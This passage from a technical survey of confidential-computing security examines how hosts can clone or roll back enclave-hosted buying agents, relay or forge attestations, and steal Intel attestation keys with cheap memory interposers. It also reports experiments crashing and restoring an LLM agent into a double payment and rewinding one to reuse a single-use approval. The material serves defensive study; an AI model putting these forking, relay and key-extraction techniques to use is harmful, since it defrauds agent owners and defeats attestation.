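Other TEEs have a similar gap. *Chimera* (2026) lists Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, which protect whole virtual machines, alongside SGX, and notes that TEEs don't guarantee that a program resumes from its latest state. Its example is a voting system, where an attacker can roll back a machine that has already voted and have it vote again.

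### Two ways to spend $1,480

A host can make a sealed agent with $1,000 spend $1,480 by forking it, through either cloning or rollback. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) writes an enclave's next state as a function *f* of its current state and its input. Suppose the agent seals its state after every payment, starts in state *s*₀ with $1,000 left, and receives two orders for $740 each as inputs *i*₁ and *i*₂. The host can run both *f*(*s*₀, *i*₁) and *f*(*s*₀, *i*₂), so the agent pays for each order as if it still had the full $1,000.

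| Step | Honest host | Rollback | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | One enclave in *s*₀: $1,000 | One enclave in *s*₀: $1,000 | Two enclaves, both in *s*₀: $1,000 each |
| Order *i*₁ | Pays; *f*(*s*₀, *i*₁) leaves $260 | Pays; *f*(*s*₀, *i*₁) leaves $260 | Copy 1 pays; *f*(*s*₀, *i*₁) leaves $260 |
| Before *i*₂ | Nothing happens | Host stops the enclave and restarts it from the old *s*₀ file | Copy 2 is still running in *s*₀ |
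| Order *i*₂ | Refuses, since only $260 is left | Pays; *f*(*s*₀, *i*₂) leaves $260 | Copy 2 pays; *f*(*s*₀, *i*₂) leaves $260 |
| Total spent | $740 | $1,480 | $1,480 |

The usual defence against rollback is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that software can raise but never lower. Each time the agent saves its state, it raises the counter and seals the new value with the state. When it restarts, it accepts a file only if the number inside matches the counter. In the rollback column, the old file contains a 0 but the counter is at 1 after the first payment, so the agent rejects the file.

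In the cloning column, both copies start while the counter is at 0, and both find a matching file. Copy 1 pays and raises the counter to 1. Copy 2 is already running, so it doesn't check its file against the counter again. It also pays, and raises the counter to 2. The counter doesn't prevent the second payment because it was designed only to catch out-of-date files, and the host never used one.

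A more careful program could catch the clone. Before each payment, it would raise the counter and check that the new value is one higher than the last value it knew. Copy 2 would expect a 1, find a 2 and stop. Proof of Luck describes a check of this kind in a protocol that uses enclaves to pick the next block in a blockchain.

The agent also has to raise the counter before it answers a quote. If it answers first and saves afterwards, the seller can read the answer, switch the machine off and restart the agent from a file that is still the latest one. If the agent raises the counter first and the host then stops it halfway, the agent may be lost because no valid file is left, but the seller can't test a quote and then undo it.

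All this assumes a counter exists. Counters in security chips wear out with use, and Wilde and colleagues report that most platforms no longer support them. Briongos and colleagues add that SGX enclaves in the cloud have no hardware counters.

### Fourteen of 72 applications

To find out how many real designs a host could fork, Briongos and colleagues took SGX projects from two public lists and removed libraries, general frameworks, attacks and anything without design documents, which left 72 applications. They read each design to check whether it sealed any state and to look for an attack that exploited the enclave's state in a meaningful way. They did not count attacks that merely crashed the service.

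Fourteen of the 72 systems, or about a fifth, were vulnerable to cloning. Three of them (NeXUS, ShieldStore and BI-SGX) had monotonic counters, which protected them from rollback. Seven others sealed no data, so a host had no old file to give them but could still run two copies at once. The remaining four were vulnerable to both cloning and rollback. Databases did worst, with nine of the 14 examined vulnerable to cloning. These findings come mostly from reading designs, and most of the systems are research projects, so the fraction is weak evidence about commercial software. It does show that people who design for a hostile operator often overlook cloning.

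The 14 fall into three classes. Five are databases that keep their essential records in memory, such as Aria. Suppose two employees share customer records in Aria, and the host starts two copies and connects each employee to a different one. Both attestations succeed because both copies are genuine. When one employee changes a record, the other never sees the change. Two buyers who share a purchasing budget through such a database could each spend all of it.

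Seven applications save their state so that they can restart. BI-SGX, which runs computations on private data, is the one on which Briongos and Soriente carried out the attack. Data owners send encrypted items to the enclave, which seals them and stores them in an outside database under an index number. Researchers then request a computation on, say, item 9. In the original design the host could return any sealed item it liked, because the index wasn't part of the sealed data. Other researchers had proposed taking the index from a monotonic counter and sealing it with the item. The attack gets around this repair:

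1. The counter stands at 7. The host starts two enclaves and gives each a different data item.
2. One enclave raises the counter to 8, and the host pauses it.
3. The other enclave raises the counter to 9.
4. The host lets both continue. Each reads the counter, finds 9, and seals its item under that number.

The database now holds two valid versions of item 9, and the host chooses which one a researcher gets. If the database held prices instead of research data, a seller could keep two valid prices for the same product and choose which one to show each buyer.

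The last two applications are proxies that hide who asked for what. In the video service PrivaTube, an enclave receives encrypted requests from many viewers and forwards them so that the video server can't match requests to people. A dishonest server can start a separate copy of the enclave for each viewer, so that every request leaving a copy must have come from its only user. A broker that pools anonymous purchase enquiries in an enclave would have the same problem, and a seller could learn which buyer was asking about which part.

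### Payments, budgets and guesses

Forks do the most damage where an agent's own memory enforces a limit. For example, an agent might release money to anyone who enters the right four-digit code, and lock itself after three wrong guesses. A host that keeps restarting it from the same file can try all 10,000 codes in 3,334 runs. Briongos and colleagues give the equivalent example of a password manager. The agent's budget in the table also failed because the only record of the first payment was in a file the host could withhold.

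Even an honest host can cause a double payment by restoring an agent after a crash, and a payee can provoke the crash. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent send $500 through a simulated bank to a payee called Bob, who also ran the service that confirmed receipts. After the payment, Bob's service returned a malformed reply that crashed the agent. The agent's software restored it to a point just before the transfer, and it paid again. Banks detect repeated requests by checking for a repeated reference number, but the restored agent had generated a new one, so the bank treated the request as a new payment. The payment was duplicated in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

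The restored agent did harm here by choosing a new random number, whereas in the Schnorr example it did harm by repeating one. An agent that can be restored should therefore choose the payment's reference number before its state is saved, or derive it from the order, so that a second attempt uses the same number.

Zheng and colleagues also reused a single-use approval. In their attack, an employee gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, lets the agent use it, and then rewinds the agent to just before it did. The agent still holds the approval, so the employee tells it to delete a different customer's data. This worked in both trials when the server checked only the approval's signature. When the server kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt.

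Software that runs agents can limit what a fork inherits if the host is honest. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a fork doesn't get its parent's limited-use permissions, and its budget comes out of what the parent has left, so an agent with $1,000 can't become two agents with $1,000 each. But a dishonest host controls this software and can skip these rules, so someone other than the host has to enforce them.

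### Keeping the record elsewhere

The bank's single ledger is still the best defence for money, and it needs no special hardware. It doesn't protect the ceiling, because the bank doesn't see quotes that the agent answered without paying.

Limiting quotes requires a trusted third party to record each one before the agent replies. An online service or the owner could do this, although an owner who is available for every quote could bargain remotely instead of sending an agent. The research systems ROTE and Narrator spread the job over a group of enclaves on different machines, and this group keeps track of other enclaves' latest states. But a host that starts two such groups, with no connection between them, can fork every agent that relies on them. To prevent this, ROTE has a trusted administrator set up the group, and Narrator records the group's members on a blockchain.

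A blockchain could serve as the third party, since it is a public record of events in a fixed order. An agent could answer only quotes that already appear on the chain. Every copy would then see the seller's trial quotes, and a copy told to stop after three quotes would find the earlier ones in the record. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same history, the seller gains nothing by running extra copies.

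Wilde and colleagues examined 29 blockchain platforms that use enclaves and found that five could still be forked. All five were vulnerable to cloning, and one was also vulnerable to rollback. The researchers tested attacks on three of the five, using test networks, and told the developers.

- On Phala, each program runs in an enclave that follows the chain. The host started a second copy and stopped sending it new blocks. After the stored value had changed from false to true, the host passed a customer's question to the isolated copy, which answered "false". The reply contained nothing to show how old it was.
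- On the Secret Network, the address of the program travelled outside the encrypted part of a customer's question. A man-in-the-middle replaced it with the address of a twin program that ran the same code. The customer's counter stood at 2, and the answer came back as 1.
- On Ten, each enclave draws a random number, and the lowest number wins the right to propose the next batch of transactions. An operator could pay one registration fee, clone the enclave afterwards and submit the best draw. The version they tested was unfinished and didn't yet return the numbers, so they demonstrated the cloning but not a win.

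Phala and the Secret Network already had an ordered record, but their answers to customers weren't tied to it. An agent's reply should include the latest block it has processed and the identity of the copy that produced it, and the customer has to check both. The customer also needs a connection to at least one honest source for the current block.

Haggling would be slow for a trading agent on a blockchain, because Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds and Bitcoin about every ten minutes. Some chains also split briefly into two competing branches, and a seller could put a different quote on each and show each copy of the agent a different branch.

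Ten's weakness is the most serious one for language-model agents. Their answers are usually partly random, so the seller can again run many copies and keep the answer it prefers. Seven of the 29 platforms avoid this by encrypting the answer so that the host can't read it. This works when the host is a bystander, but not when the host is the seller, because the answer is meant for the seller to read.

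### Detecting a clone through the cache

CloneBuster, the tool that Briongos and Soriente built, detects copies without a third party. It uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all programs on the machine share. The cache is divided into many sets, each with room for 16 blocks of data on the test machine. A protected enclave fills 12 places in each set of a chosen group and repeatedly measures how long it takes to read its data back. A second copy of the same program also needs 12 places in each of those sets. Since 24 blocks don't fit into 16 places, the copies keep pushing out each other's data, and the slower reads reveal that another copy is running.

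A hostile operating system may try to steer the two copies into different cache sets. It controls four of the ten address bits that select a set, so it can choose among 16 sets. CloneBuster fixes the other six bits and monitors all 16 sets, so the copies always collide.

Briongos and colleagues report that CloneBuster achieved an F1 score of up to 0.99, even with a program running in the background that uses the cache heavily. The F1 score combines missed clones and false alarms into one number, where 1 means no errors. In the BI-SGX attack, CloneBuster missed a clone in 0.04 percent of cases and raised a false alarm in 0.15 percent. It slowed a set of cryptographic programs by a little under 5 percent. The host can trigger false alarms by filling the cache with junk data, but that only stops the agent, which the host can do anyway.

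The design has a serious weakness when the agent runs on a seller's machine. Briongos and Soriente built it for a cloud whose owner is honest but whose operating system an attacker has taken over. The enclave has to know the layout of the processor's cache, and they assume that a cloud company has no reason to lie about its hardware, but a seller who owns the machine does have a reason. The current version also doesn't handle an operating system that slows down the enclave's improvised clock, which can make a slow read look fast. And a seller who can restart a stopped agent thousands of times may eventually get one of the rare misses.

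CloneBuster also detects only copies that run at the same time. If the seller starts one enclave, gets an answer, stops it and starts the next from an old file, the two copies are never in the cache at the same time. To catch this, the tool needs either a counter, which cloud machines lack, or an outside record.

A simpler defence is for the platform to refuse to start a second copy. SGX does not do this, but Keyfort, a design for small devices described in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), does. Its security monitor, the trusted software that starts enclaves, checks whether an enclave with the same measurement is already active, and it restores saved state only from the latest version.

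### An agent that saves nothing

An owner who has to use SGX as it is can eliminate the sealed file that clones share. The agent creates a new pair of keys each time it starts and never writes the private key, the ceiling or anything else to disk. Wilde and colleagues call this an ephemeral identity. In Twilight, a payment network that works this way, the sender encrypts each payment with the public key of one particular enclave. If a dishonest operator passes the same payment to a second copy, that copy can't decrypt it because it has a different private key.

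For the buying agent, this means omitting the last step of the attestation procedure, in which the agent seals the ceiling for later use. The seller can still start any number of enclaves that pass attestation, but only the one that received the ceiling from the owner has it. SGX prevents the seller from copying that enclave's live memory, and there is no old file to restore. The agent can therefore limit the number of quotes, much as a one-time program is limited to a single input, by keeping a count in memory that the seller can't reset.

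The drawback is that a crash destroys the agent. This is tolerable for a purchase that takes an afternoon, since the owner can attest a new enclave and send the price ceiling again. But the owner can't distinguish a real crash from a seller who has read the agent's answer and shut down the enclave. If the agent answers one quote per run, an owner who sends the ceiling again after each of nine supposed crashes lets the seller get answers to all ten quotes.

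## Attestation relayed from another machine

A valid attestation shows the owner that a genuine processor somewhere is running the right program, but not that this processor is at the other end of the connection. In a relay attack, a dishonest machine answers the owner's challenge with a genuine attestation from a different machine, and the owner then sends secrets to the dishonest machine.

### The cuckoo attack

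*Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) described this attack on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a cheap security chip in many PCs. A TPM records a hash of each program the computer loads. When a verifier sends a nonce, the chip signs the nonce and these records with its own key. The manufacturer certifies that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, but doesn't certify which computer that TPM is in.

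Suppose Alice has kept thieves away from her PC but worries that it has malware. She uses a small trusted device, such as a USB fob, as the verifier. The attacker owns a second computer with its own TPM.

1. Alice's device sends a challenge to her PC.
2. Malware on the PC forwards the challenge to the attacker's computer, which runs exactly the software Alice expects.
3. The attacker's TPM signs an accurate report, and the malware passes it back.
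4. The device accepts the report. Alice types in her secrets, and the malware copies them.

Encrypting the secrets with the attested TPM's key wouldn't help, because TPMs resist only software attacks and the attacker can take this one apart. Parno named the attack after the cuckoo, which replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

To find the faulty assumption, Parno wrote the situation out in logic. In simplified form, the rules are:

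- If a trusted person vouches for a computer's physical security, the computer is physically secure.
- A TPM is trustworthy if the computer it is in is physically secure, and untrustworthy if not.
- A computer is trustworthy if its TPM is, and untrustworthy if not.
- If a computer reports that a certain TPM is installed in it, the TPM is in that computer.

Alice vouches for her PC, so it is physically secure. The malware makes the PC report that it contains the attacker's TPM, so by the last rule, the TPM is in the PC. Because the PC is secure, both the TPM and the PC are trustworthy. But the TPM is also in the attacker's computer, which isn't secure, so both the TPM and the PC are untrustworthy. The contradiction comes from the last rule, which lets a suspect computer identify its own TPM.

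Cutting the PC's network connection doesn't fix that rule, because the attacker can extract the TPM's private key in advance and give it to the malware, which then imitates the chip offline. Removing the malware first is circular, because Alice wanted the TPM in order to detect malware. The remaining options are to give Alice a connection to the chip that software can't redirect, or the chip's public key from a source she trusts.

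| Repair | Drawback |
|---|---|
| A new port wired directly to the TPM | Manufacturers must agree on a new connector |
| An existing USB or FireWire port | Malware can control what the port reaches |
| A button that starts trusted code and connects the device to the TPM | Needs new hardware, and fails if the user plugs in the device before pressing it |
| A barcode or printed string on the case with a hash of the TPM's key | Someone can cover or replace it on a public machine, and a long string is easy to mistype |
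| Start-up software that displays the TPM's identity after a reboot | Many PCs don't protect this software, and the user can't tell which do |
| A third party's certificate that ties the TPM to one machine | The third party must first identify the chip itself |

Parno considered the new port the most secure but unlikely to be built, and preferred the printed string among the practical options. None was fully satisfactory, so Parno left the problem open. Most of these repairs need someone at the machine, which rules them out for an owner whose agent runs on a distant server. The certificate does not, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a modern version in which the organisation that runs a machine certifies its chip's number.

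### Checking that the chip is nearby

A verifier could also time the reply, since a signal takes longer to reach a distant chip. Parno rejected this for TPMs because their signing times varied a lot and were half a second or more, and light could circle the earth about four times while an average TPM computed one signature.

*Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink, Sherman and colleagues, 2011) tried to detect this kind of relay by timing many signatures together. In its version of the attack, someone steals a public kiosk and replaces it with an imposter that forwards every challenge to the stolen machine. The user already knows the right public key, so a printed copy of it would not help. Instead, the user's smart card requests a series of signed reports and compares the total time with earlier measurements of the real kiosk.

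They calculated that the imposter could hide a delay of only about 0.8 milliseconds in the normal variation. Forwarding the 1.5 megabytes of messages that quickly would require a 14.8-gigabit-per-second link, which in 2011 meant using a cable that somebody might notice.

The calculation is optimistic because Fink and colleagues timed the card and the TPM separately, and used only the largest group of similar timings from each. The card's timings fell into two groups of about equal size, 0.6 seconds apart. Rejecting the slower group would exclude about half of all honest kiosks, but accepting it would give the imposter 0.6 seconds, enough to forward the messages over a link of about 20 megabits per second.

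*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret key instead of timing to detect relayed attestations. Two enclaves from the same developer can derive the same key if they run on the same machine, so an enclave can reject an attestation relayed from elsewhere. But this only helps an enclave check another on its own machine, and the agent's owner is usually on a different one.

### An order read on the way

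A distant owner can instead tie the attestation to the connection. Most secure connections use TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages. In the opening handshake, the server presents a certificate for its name and proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two sides agree on fresh encryption keys. Attested TLS adds an attestation to this handshake.

Checking both the certificate and the attestation isn't enough, because they may come from different machines. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call an attack that exploits this an endpoint-substitution relay. Suppose the buying agent runs in a TEE at a cloud company, and its owner wants to tell it to buy one machine part for $740 or less. An attacker working for the seller can redirect the owner's traffic and has whatever keys the owner's checks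 require.

1. The owner's software connects to the attacker's server, which presents an acceptable certificate and an acceptable attestation.
2. The software accepts both and sends the order.
3. The attacker decrypts the order and tells the seller about the $740 ceiling.
4. The attacker forwards the order, unchanged, over a separate connection to the real agent.
5. The agent bargains as its owner intended, but the seller refuses to go below $740. The agent accepts.
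6. The attacker passes the agent's genuine confirmation back to the owner.

The owner gets the part, a correct receipt and a price within the limit. The only loss is the $140 paid above the market price, which the owner may attribute to a tough seller. Inspecting the real agent wouldn't reveal the attack either, because the agent followed its instructions throughout.

The attack succeeds only if the owner accepts the false endpoint and sends the order, and the attacker can read it. If the order has a second layer of encryption that ends inside the TEE, the attacker has to break that too.

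### Two routes to a false endpoint

Gu and colleagues describe two ways to carry out the attack, both of which require the attacker to pass the identity check. This is trivial if the owner accepts self-signed certificates. Otherwise the attacker needs the private key of a certificate that the owner accepts for the service, or for the particular machine if the check is that specific.

On the first route, the attacker uses a live TEE that passes the owner's attestation check. If the owner accepts any genuine chip from the manufacturer, the attacker could buy or rent one. If the service provider must also authorise each machine, the attacker needs that authorisation too. The attacker must still get the order out of the TEE. An honest program wouldn't reveal it, so the attacker might break into the hardware or exploit a check so loose that it accepts the attacker's own program.

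The second route needs only an ordinary computer. The attacker steals the secret key that the attestation endorses, copies it to that computer and presents the genuine attestation there. The difficulty depends on how the service uses its keys. In six of the 14 designs and configurations that Gu and colleagues compare, one long-lived key serves both the certificate and the attestation, so stealing it defeats both checks. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Alibaba's confidential AI service use separate keys and renew the attested one periodically. An attacker would have to steal both keys, and the attested key would stop working at the next renewal.

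### What the chip has to sign

Binding an attestation to something means including that thing in the data the chip signs. Binding it to a nonce alone doesn't prevent a relay. *Separate but Together* (Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the attacker can forward the owner's nonce to the real TEE and return the signed answer.

Binding the attestation to the server's public key stops this attack as long as the private key stays secret. But private keys can leak, as with the Heartbleed bug of 2014, which exposed the memory of many web servers. An attacker with the leaked key can sign a handshake on another machine and present the real TEE's attestation for that key.

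An attestation is best bound to something that exists only for the current connection. In TLS 1.3, each side generates a new secret number and sends a key share computed from it. In a version with small numbers, each side raises 5 to the power of its secret number and sends the remainder after division by 23. Real key shares are far larger.

- The owner draws 7 and sends 5^7 mod 23 = 17.
- The agent draws 9 and sends 5^9 mod 23 = 11.
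- The owner computes 11^7 mod 23 = 7, and the agent computes 17^9 mod 23 = 7.

Both now have the shared secret 7, from which they derive their encryption keys. An eavesdropper who sees 17 and 11 could work out the secret in this small example, but not with numbers of realistic size.

To read the order, the attacker has to replace the agent's share with its own. If the attacker draws 4, its share is 5^4 mod 23 = 4, and its shared secret with the owner is 8. But the real TEE attests the agent's share, 11, and the owner received 4, so the check fails. If the attacker forwards the 11 instead, the check succeeds, but the attacker doesn't know the agent's secret number and can't decrypt the order. A stolen certificate key doesn't help in either case.

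*Separate but Together* applies this idea in a protocol called TLS+RA. The TEE signs a hash of the opening messages, the nonce and the shared secret. Weinhold and colleagues argue that the hash has to include the secret, because anyone on the network can see the other inputs, and a hash of those alone might allow a relay. A man-in-the-middle shares one secret with the owner and a different one with the agent, so the two hashes don't match.

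The protocol adds no extra trips across the network. With an AMD TEE and a network delay of 80 milliseconds in each direction, it lengthened the handshake by 5 percent. Attesting after the handshake more than doubled the set-up time at delays of 10 milliseconds or more. However, Weinhold and colleagues had to modify OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, to get the secret early enough for TLS+RA.

### TLSLatch

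Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch to bind an attestation to the current session without changing the TLS library, the application or its certificates. It consists of an observer inside the server's TEE and a gate on the client's computer.

1. The gate lets the client's first handshake message through and holds back everything the client sends after it.
2. The server replies with its key share. The observer sees the share leave and checks that it belongs to a live connection on its own machine.
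3. The TEE signs an attestation that contains a hash of the share.
4. The client computes the same hash from the share it received and checks the attestation. TLS checks the certificate as usual.
5. If the attestation is valid, the gate releases the waiting data and leaves the connection alone from then on. If not, the order never leaves the client's computer.

TLSLatch binds only to the public share, not to the shared secret. This binding would be useless if an attacker could submit a share and have the TEE attest it. The observer therefore never accepts a share from outside, and the owner has to trust the observer and the operating system around it to enforce this rule.

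Gu and colleagues tested TLSLatch on a server with a Hygon processor and on Linux, Windows and Mac clients. It added between 2.9 and 5.8 milliseconds to a 1-kilobyte request, and at most 4.6 percent to the time of a 64-megabyte transfer. That delay is negligible when buying a machine part, but it matters more for a busy service, because the server generates attestations one at a time and each takes about 3.4 milliseconds. With 64 simultaneous requests, the server handled 271 new connections per second, compared with about 3,100 for ordinary TLS.

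A faster version, TLSLatch-Batch, lets requests through immediately and checks many connections together afterwards. It reached 94 percent of the speed of ordinary TLS, but the oldest connection in each batch waited 4.4 to 4.7 seconds on average for confirmation. By then a seller could have read the ceiling and quoted $740, so TLSLatch-Batch is unsuitable for sending a reservation price.

The security proof covers an attacker who controls the network and has stolen the certificate's private key. This attacker can recover a random ℓ-bit secret with probability at most 2^−ℓ, plus a negligible amount. If the ceiling is equally likely to be any of 1,024 prices, ℓ is 10 and the probability is about 1 in 1,024, no better than a guess. The bound doesn't include what the seller can learn from the agent's own answers, so it doesn't protect against the ten quotes.

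The proof also assumes that nobody can forge an attestation, that the server's software keeps each session's secret inside the TEE, and that the attacker has no accepted TEE that leaks orders. Without the last assumption, the first route works again. The client must also turn off TLS session resumption and early data, which is data sent before the server has replied. With early data, the client could send the order before it had a server share to check.

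### Diversion to an identical agent

Some attested TLS designs replace the usual certificate with an attestation. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two of these, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft standard called TLS-a. Neither lets the client verify the server's identity, so an attacker can divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. An attacker who compromises one such TEE anywhere puts every client of that software at risk.

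Sakurai argues that a diversion is harmful only if it leads to a machine open to physical attack, since an attested program should behave the same everywhere. That seems too narrow for a trading agent. Suppose a diversion takes the owner's connection from a neutral cloud to an identical agent on the seller's SGX server. If the agent seals its ceiling there, the seller can start clones and try the ten quotes on them without tampering with the hardware. An owner who cares who hosts the agent therefore needs to check the server's identity as well as its program.

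### Relays against products in use

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) studied designs that attest during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks, to model seven ways of binding the attestation. All seven, which use nonces, the server's public key and a value computed from the client's first message, alone or in combination, were vulnerable to relays.

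One affected product was Cocos AI, a system for running AI in TEEs. Versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 bound the attestation to a short-lived key but not to the TLS connection, so an attacker who extracted that key could relay the session, according to the vulnerability record *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*. The flaw's severity is listed there as 7.5 out of 10.

How serious this is depends on how easily the key can leak. Sakurai assumes that a leak requires a physical attack and does not consider bugs in the program. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, who found the flaw, disagree. Their paper *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026) lists faulty software, keys supplied from outside the TEE, and cloned or rolled-back random number generators as other causes. The last is realistic, since restarting a server from a snapshot has produced repeated keys in experiments.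 A design that fails when one short-lived key leaks is therefore a poor choice for an agent whose host may be dishonest.

The finders also want a stronger guarantee than binding to the shared secret. TLS derives several keys from that secret, first for the rest of the handshake and later for application data such as the order. The finders want the key that encrypts the order to be the same in the session where the server produced the attestation and the session where the client accepts it. That key depends on the server's last handshake message, so an attestation made during the handshake is made too early to be bound to it.

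TLSLatch also falls short by this standard. Gu and colleagues defend it on the grounds that the client sends the order only after both the attestation and the normal TLS checks succeed. That defence is reasonable if the observer is honest, but their proof assumes an honest observer, and they argued it by hand instead of checking it with a tool such as ProVerif.

### The standards dispute

*Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, aimed for a binding that would rule out replays and relays. Its proponents withdrew it on 23 July 2026, after researchers had shown that it was vulnerable. Sardar and colleagues report that the Confidential Computing Consortium archived its own vulnerable demonstration code on 22 July, and that in September the company Privasys switched to attestation after the handshake. They consider products from Meta and Edgeless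 Systems still vulnerable. They are campaigning against attestation during the handshake, but vendors have confirmed many of their findings in published security notices.

The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* working group is meant to produce a standard. Its charter calls for fresh attestations bound to the TLS 1.3 connection, and for formal analysis alongside the design work. It rules out changes to existing TLS messages or to how TLS derives its keys. By October 2026 the group had adopted only a document on use cases and security goals.

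There are two competing proposals for the protocol itself. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS)*, propose attesting during the handshake and, if needed, again later. Sardar and colleagues object that the first attestation still isn't bound to any shared secret, and that the later one makes the first unnecessary. The other proposal is to attest only after the handshake, using exported authenticators, which prove identity inside an already encrypted connection.

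For an owner sending a price ceiling, attesting after the TLS handshake looks like the better choice, as long as the owner's software withholds the ceiling until the attestation check succeeds. TLS libraries already give applications a value derived from the session's secrets, so the TEE can sign that value without any change to TLS. The extra trip across the network adds a fraction of a second to a purchase that may take an afternoon.

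## Attestation forged with physical access

TLSLatch and similar defences assume that only a genuine TEE can produce an attestation. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that anyone who can open a server and attach a probe to its memory can steal the key that Intel's attestations depend on. An ordinary computer with that key can produce attestations that verifiers accept as genuine. Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared shortly before.

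### Reading encrypted memory

A processor keeps most of a program's data in separate memory chips, which it reads and writes over a set of wires called the memory bus. A TEE encrypts this data before it leaves the processor. An attacker can put a small circuit board called an interposer between the processor and the memory and record the traffic, but sees only encrypted data, or ciphertext.

The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic. Current server processors combine the data with a secret key and the memory address, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. Suppose the buying agent copies each price it considers to one fixed address. The seller quotes $600 and sees the ciphertext 8F2C on the bus, then quotes $601 and sees 13A7. After enough quotes, the seller has a dictionary of prices and ciphertexts for that address. If the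 agent later copies its secret ceiling there and D05E appears, the seller looks it up and learns that the ceiling is $740, without breaking the encryption.

Intel similarly describes WireTap as a ciphertext-to-plaintext dictionary for data with few possible values. Earlier SGX processors, made for PCs, prevented this by mixing in a value that changed with every write, so the same price produced different ciphertext each time. But that method supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, so Intel dropped it on servers to protect up to a terabyte.

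### Stealing a signing key

A long random key has far too many possible values for such a dictionary, but the software that uses the key handles it in small pieces. To sign something in a scheme such as Schnorr, the software does a long calculation with a secret random number *k*. To save time, it prepares a table of partial results, reads *k* a few bits at a time and fetches the matching entry for each group.

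Suppose the software reads *k* two bits at a time, so the table has four entries, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. If *k* is 20, or 010100 in binary, the software fetches entries 01, 01 and 00. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the table's ciphertexts and matched each fetched entry against it to recover *k* piece by piece.

An attacker who knows *k* can compute the signing key from a single signature. In the earlier Schnorr example, *s* = *k* + *c*·*x* mod 101, where *s* = 3, *k* = 20 and *c* = 5, so 5*x* = 3 − 20 = −17, which is the same as 84 mod 101. The key *x* is 37, because 5·37 = 185 = 84 + 101. Intel's signatures use a different formula, but an attacker who knows *k* can solve it for the key in the same way.

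### Signing for a program with no protection

Intel doesn't sign each attestation itself. It delegates the job in three steps.

1. Intel issues a certificate for a key that belongs to one machine, the provisioning certification key.
2. An Intel enclave on that machine uses this key to certify a second key, the attestation key.
3. Another Intel enclave signs attestations with this second key.

A verifier checks an attestation by following its signatures back to Intel. Chuang and colleagues stole the provisioning certification key and used it to certify an attestation key they had generated themselves. They could then sign any statement, on any computer, with a valid signature. Intel's SGX and TDX both rely on the provisioning certification key, so stealing it breaks attestation for both.

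A seller with such a key doesn't need to run the buying agent in an enclave, or at all. When the owner sends a nonce, the seller signs a statement containing the nonce, the measurement the owner expects and a public key. The seller holds the matching private key, so when the owner encrypts the $740 ceiling with the public key, the seller can decrypt it without clones or the ten quotes. Binding the attestation to the TLS connection doesn't help, because the seller can sign the key share of its own connection.

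Requiring the latest security updates doesn't help either. Intel's verification software grades each machine by its updates, and the machine that Chuang and colleagues attacked had the highest grade, UpToDate.

### Fifteen minutes and $1,000

Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues carried out the attack for less than $1,000 with secondhand parts, and judged that a hobbyist could do the same. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that WireTap took less than 45 minutes to obtain a signing key and TEE.fail took about 15 minutes.

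Battering RAM is cheaper still, using an interposer that researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built for less than 50 euros. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, but Battering RAM interferes with it so that two addresses point to the same memory location. The attacker can then read and change protected memory through the second address.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
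|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Redirects memory traffic | Records memory traffic | Records memory traffic |
| Equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Intel processors | 3rd-generation Xeon | 3rd-generation Xeon | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
| AMD processors | Servers with SEV-SNP | None reported | Zen 5 EPYC |

The list of Intel processors comes from Intel's own announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's newest processors hide a protected virtual machine's ciphertext from the software that manages the machine, but an interposer reads the ciphertext from the wires. On such a machine, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, but they did not extract AMD's own attestation key. Losing its own signing key could be just as bad for a trading agent, because the host could sign orders in its name.

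### BuilderNet and its operators

BuilderNet is a network of Ethereum block builders, which choose the transactions that go into the next block and their order. A dishonest builder who sees a large buy order can front-run it by buying first, letting the order push the price up and then selling at a profit. BuilderNet runs its builders inside TDX so that their operators can't see the orders, and it processes millions of dollars' worth of them a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could use a forged attestation to extract the network's configuration secrets and front-run without detection.

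Flashbots, the company behind BuilderNet, replied that the attack doesn't apply to its network or enable front-running on it. The researchers had attacked a non-production copy in a laboratory. The live network accepts only operators who use approved clouds, where they can't touch the hardware. It verifies each machine's attestation and also checks its IP address against a list.

Flashbots is right that the test didn't break the live network. But its reply also supports the researchers' main point, since the live network is safe only because it doesn't rely on attestation alone. Flashbots eventually wants to open BuilderNet to operators it hasn't approved, and says it will need a way to prove their machines are in approved data centres.

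### A borrowed GPU and a master key

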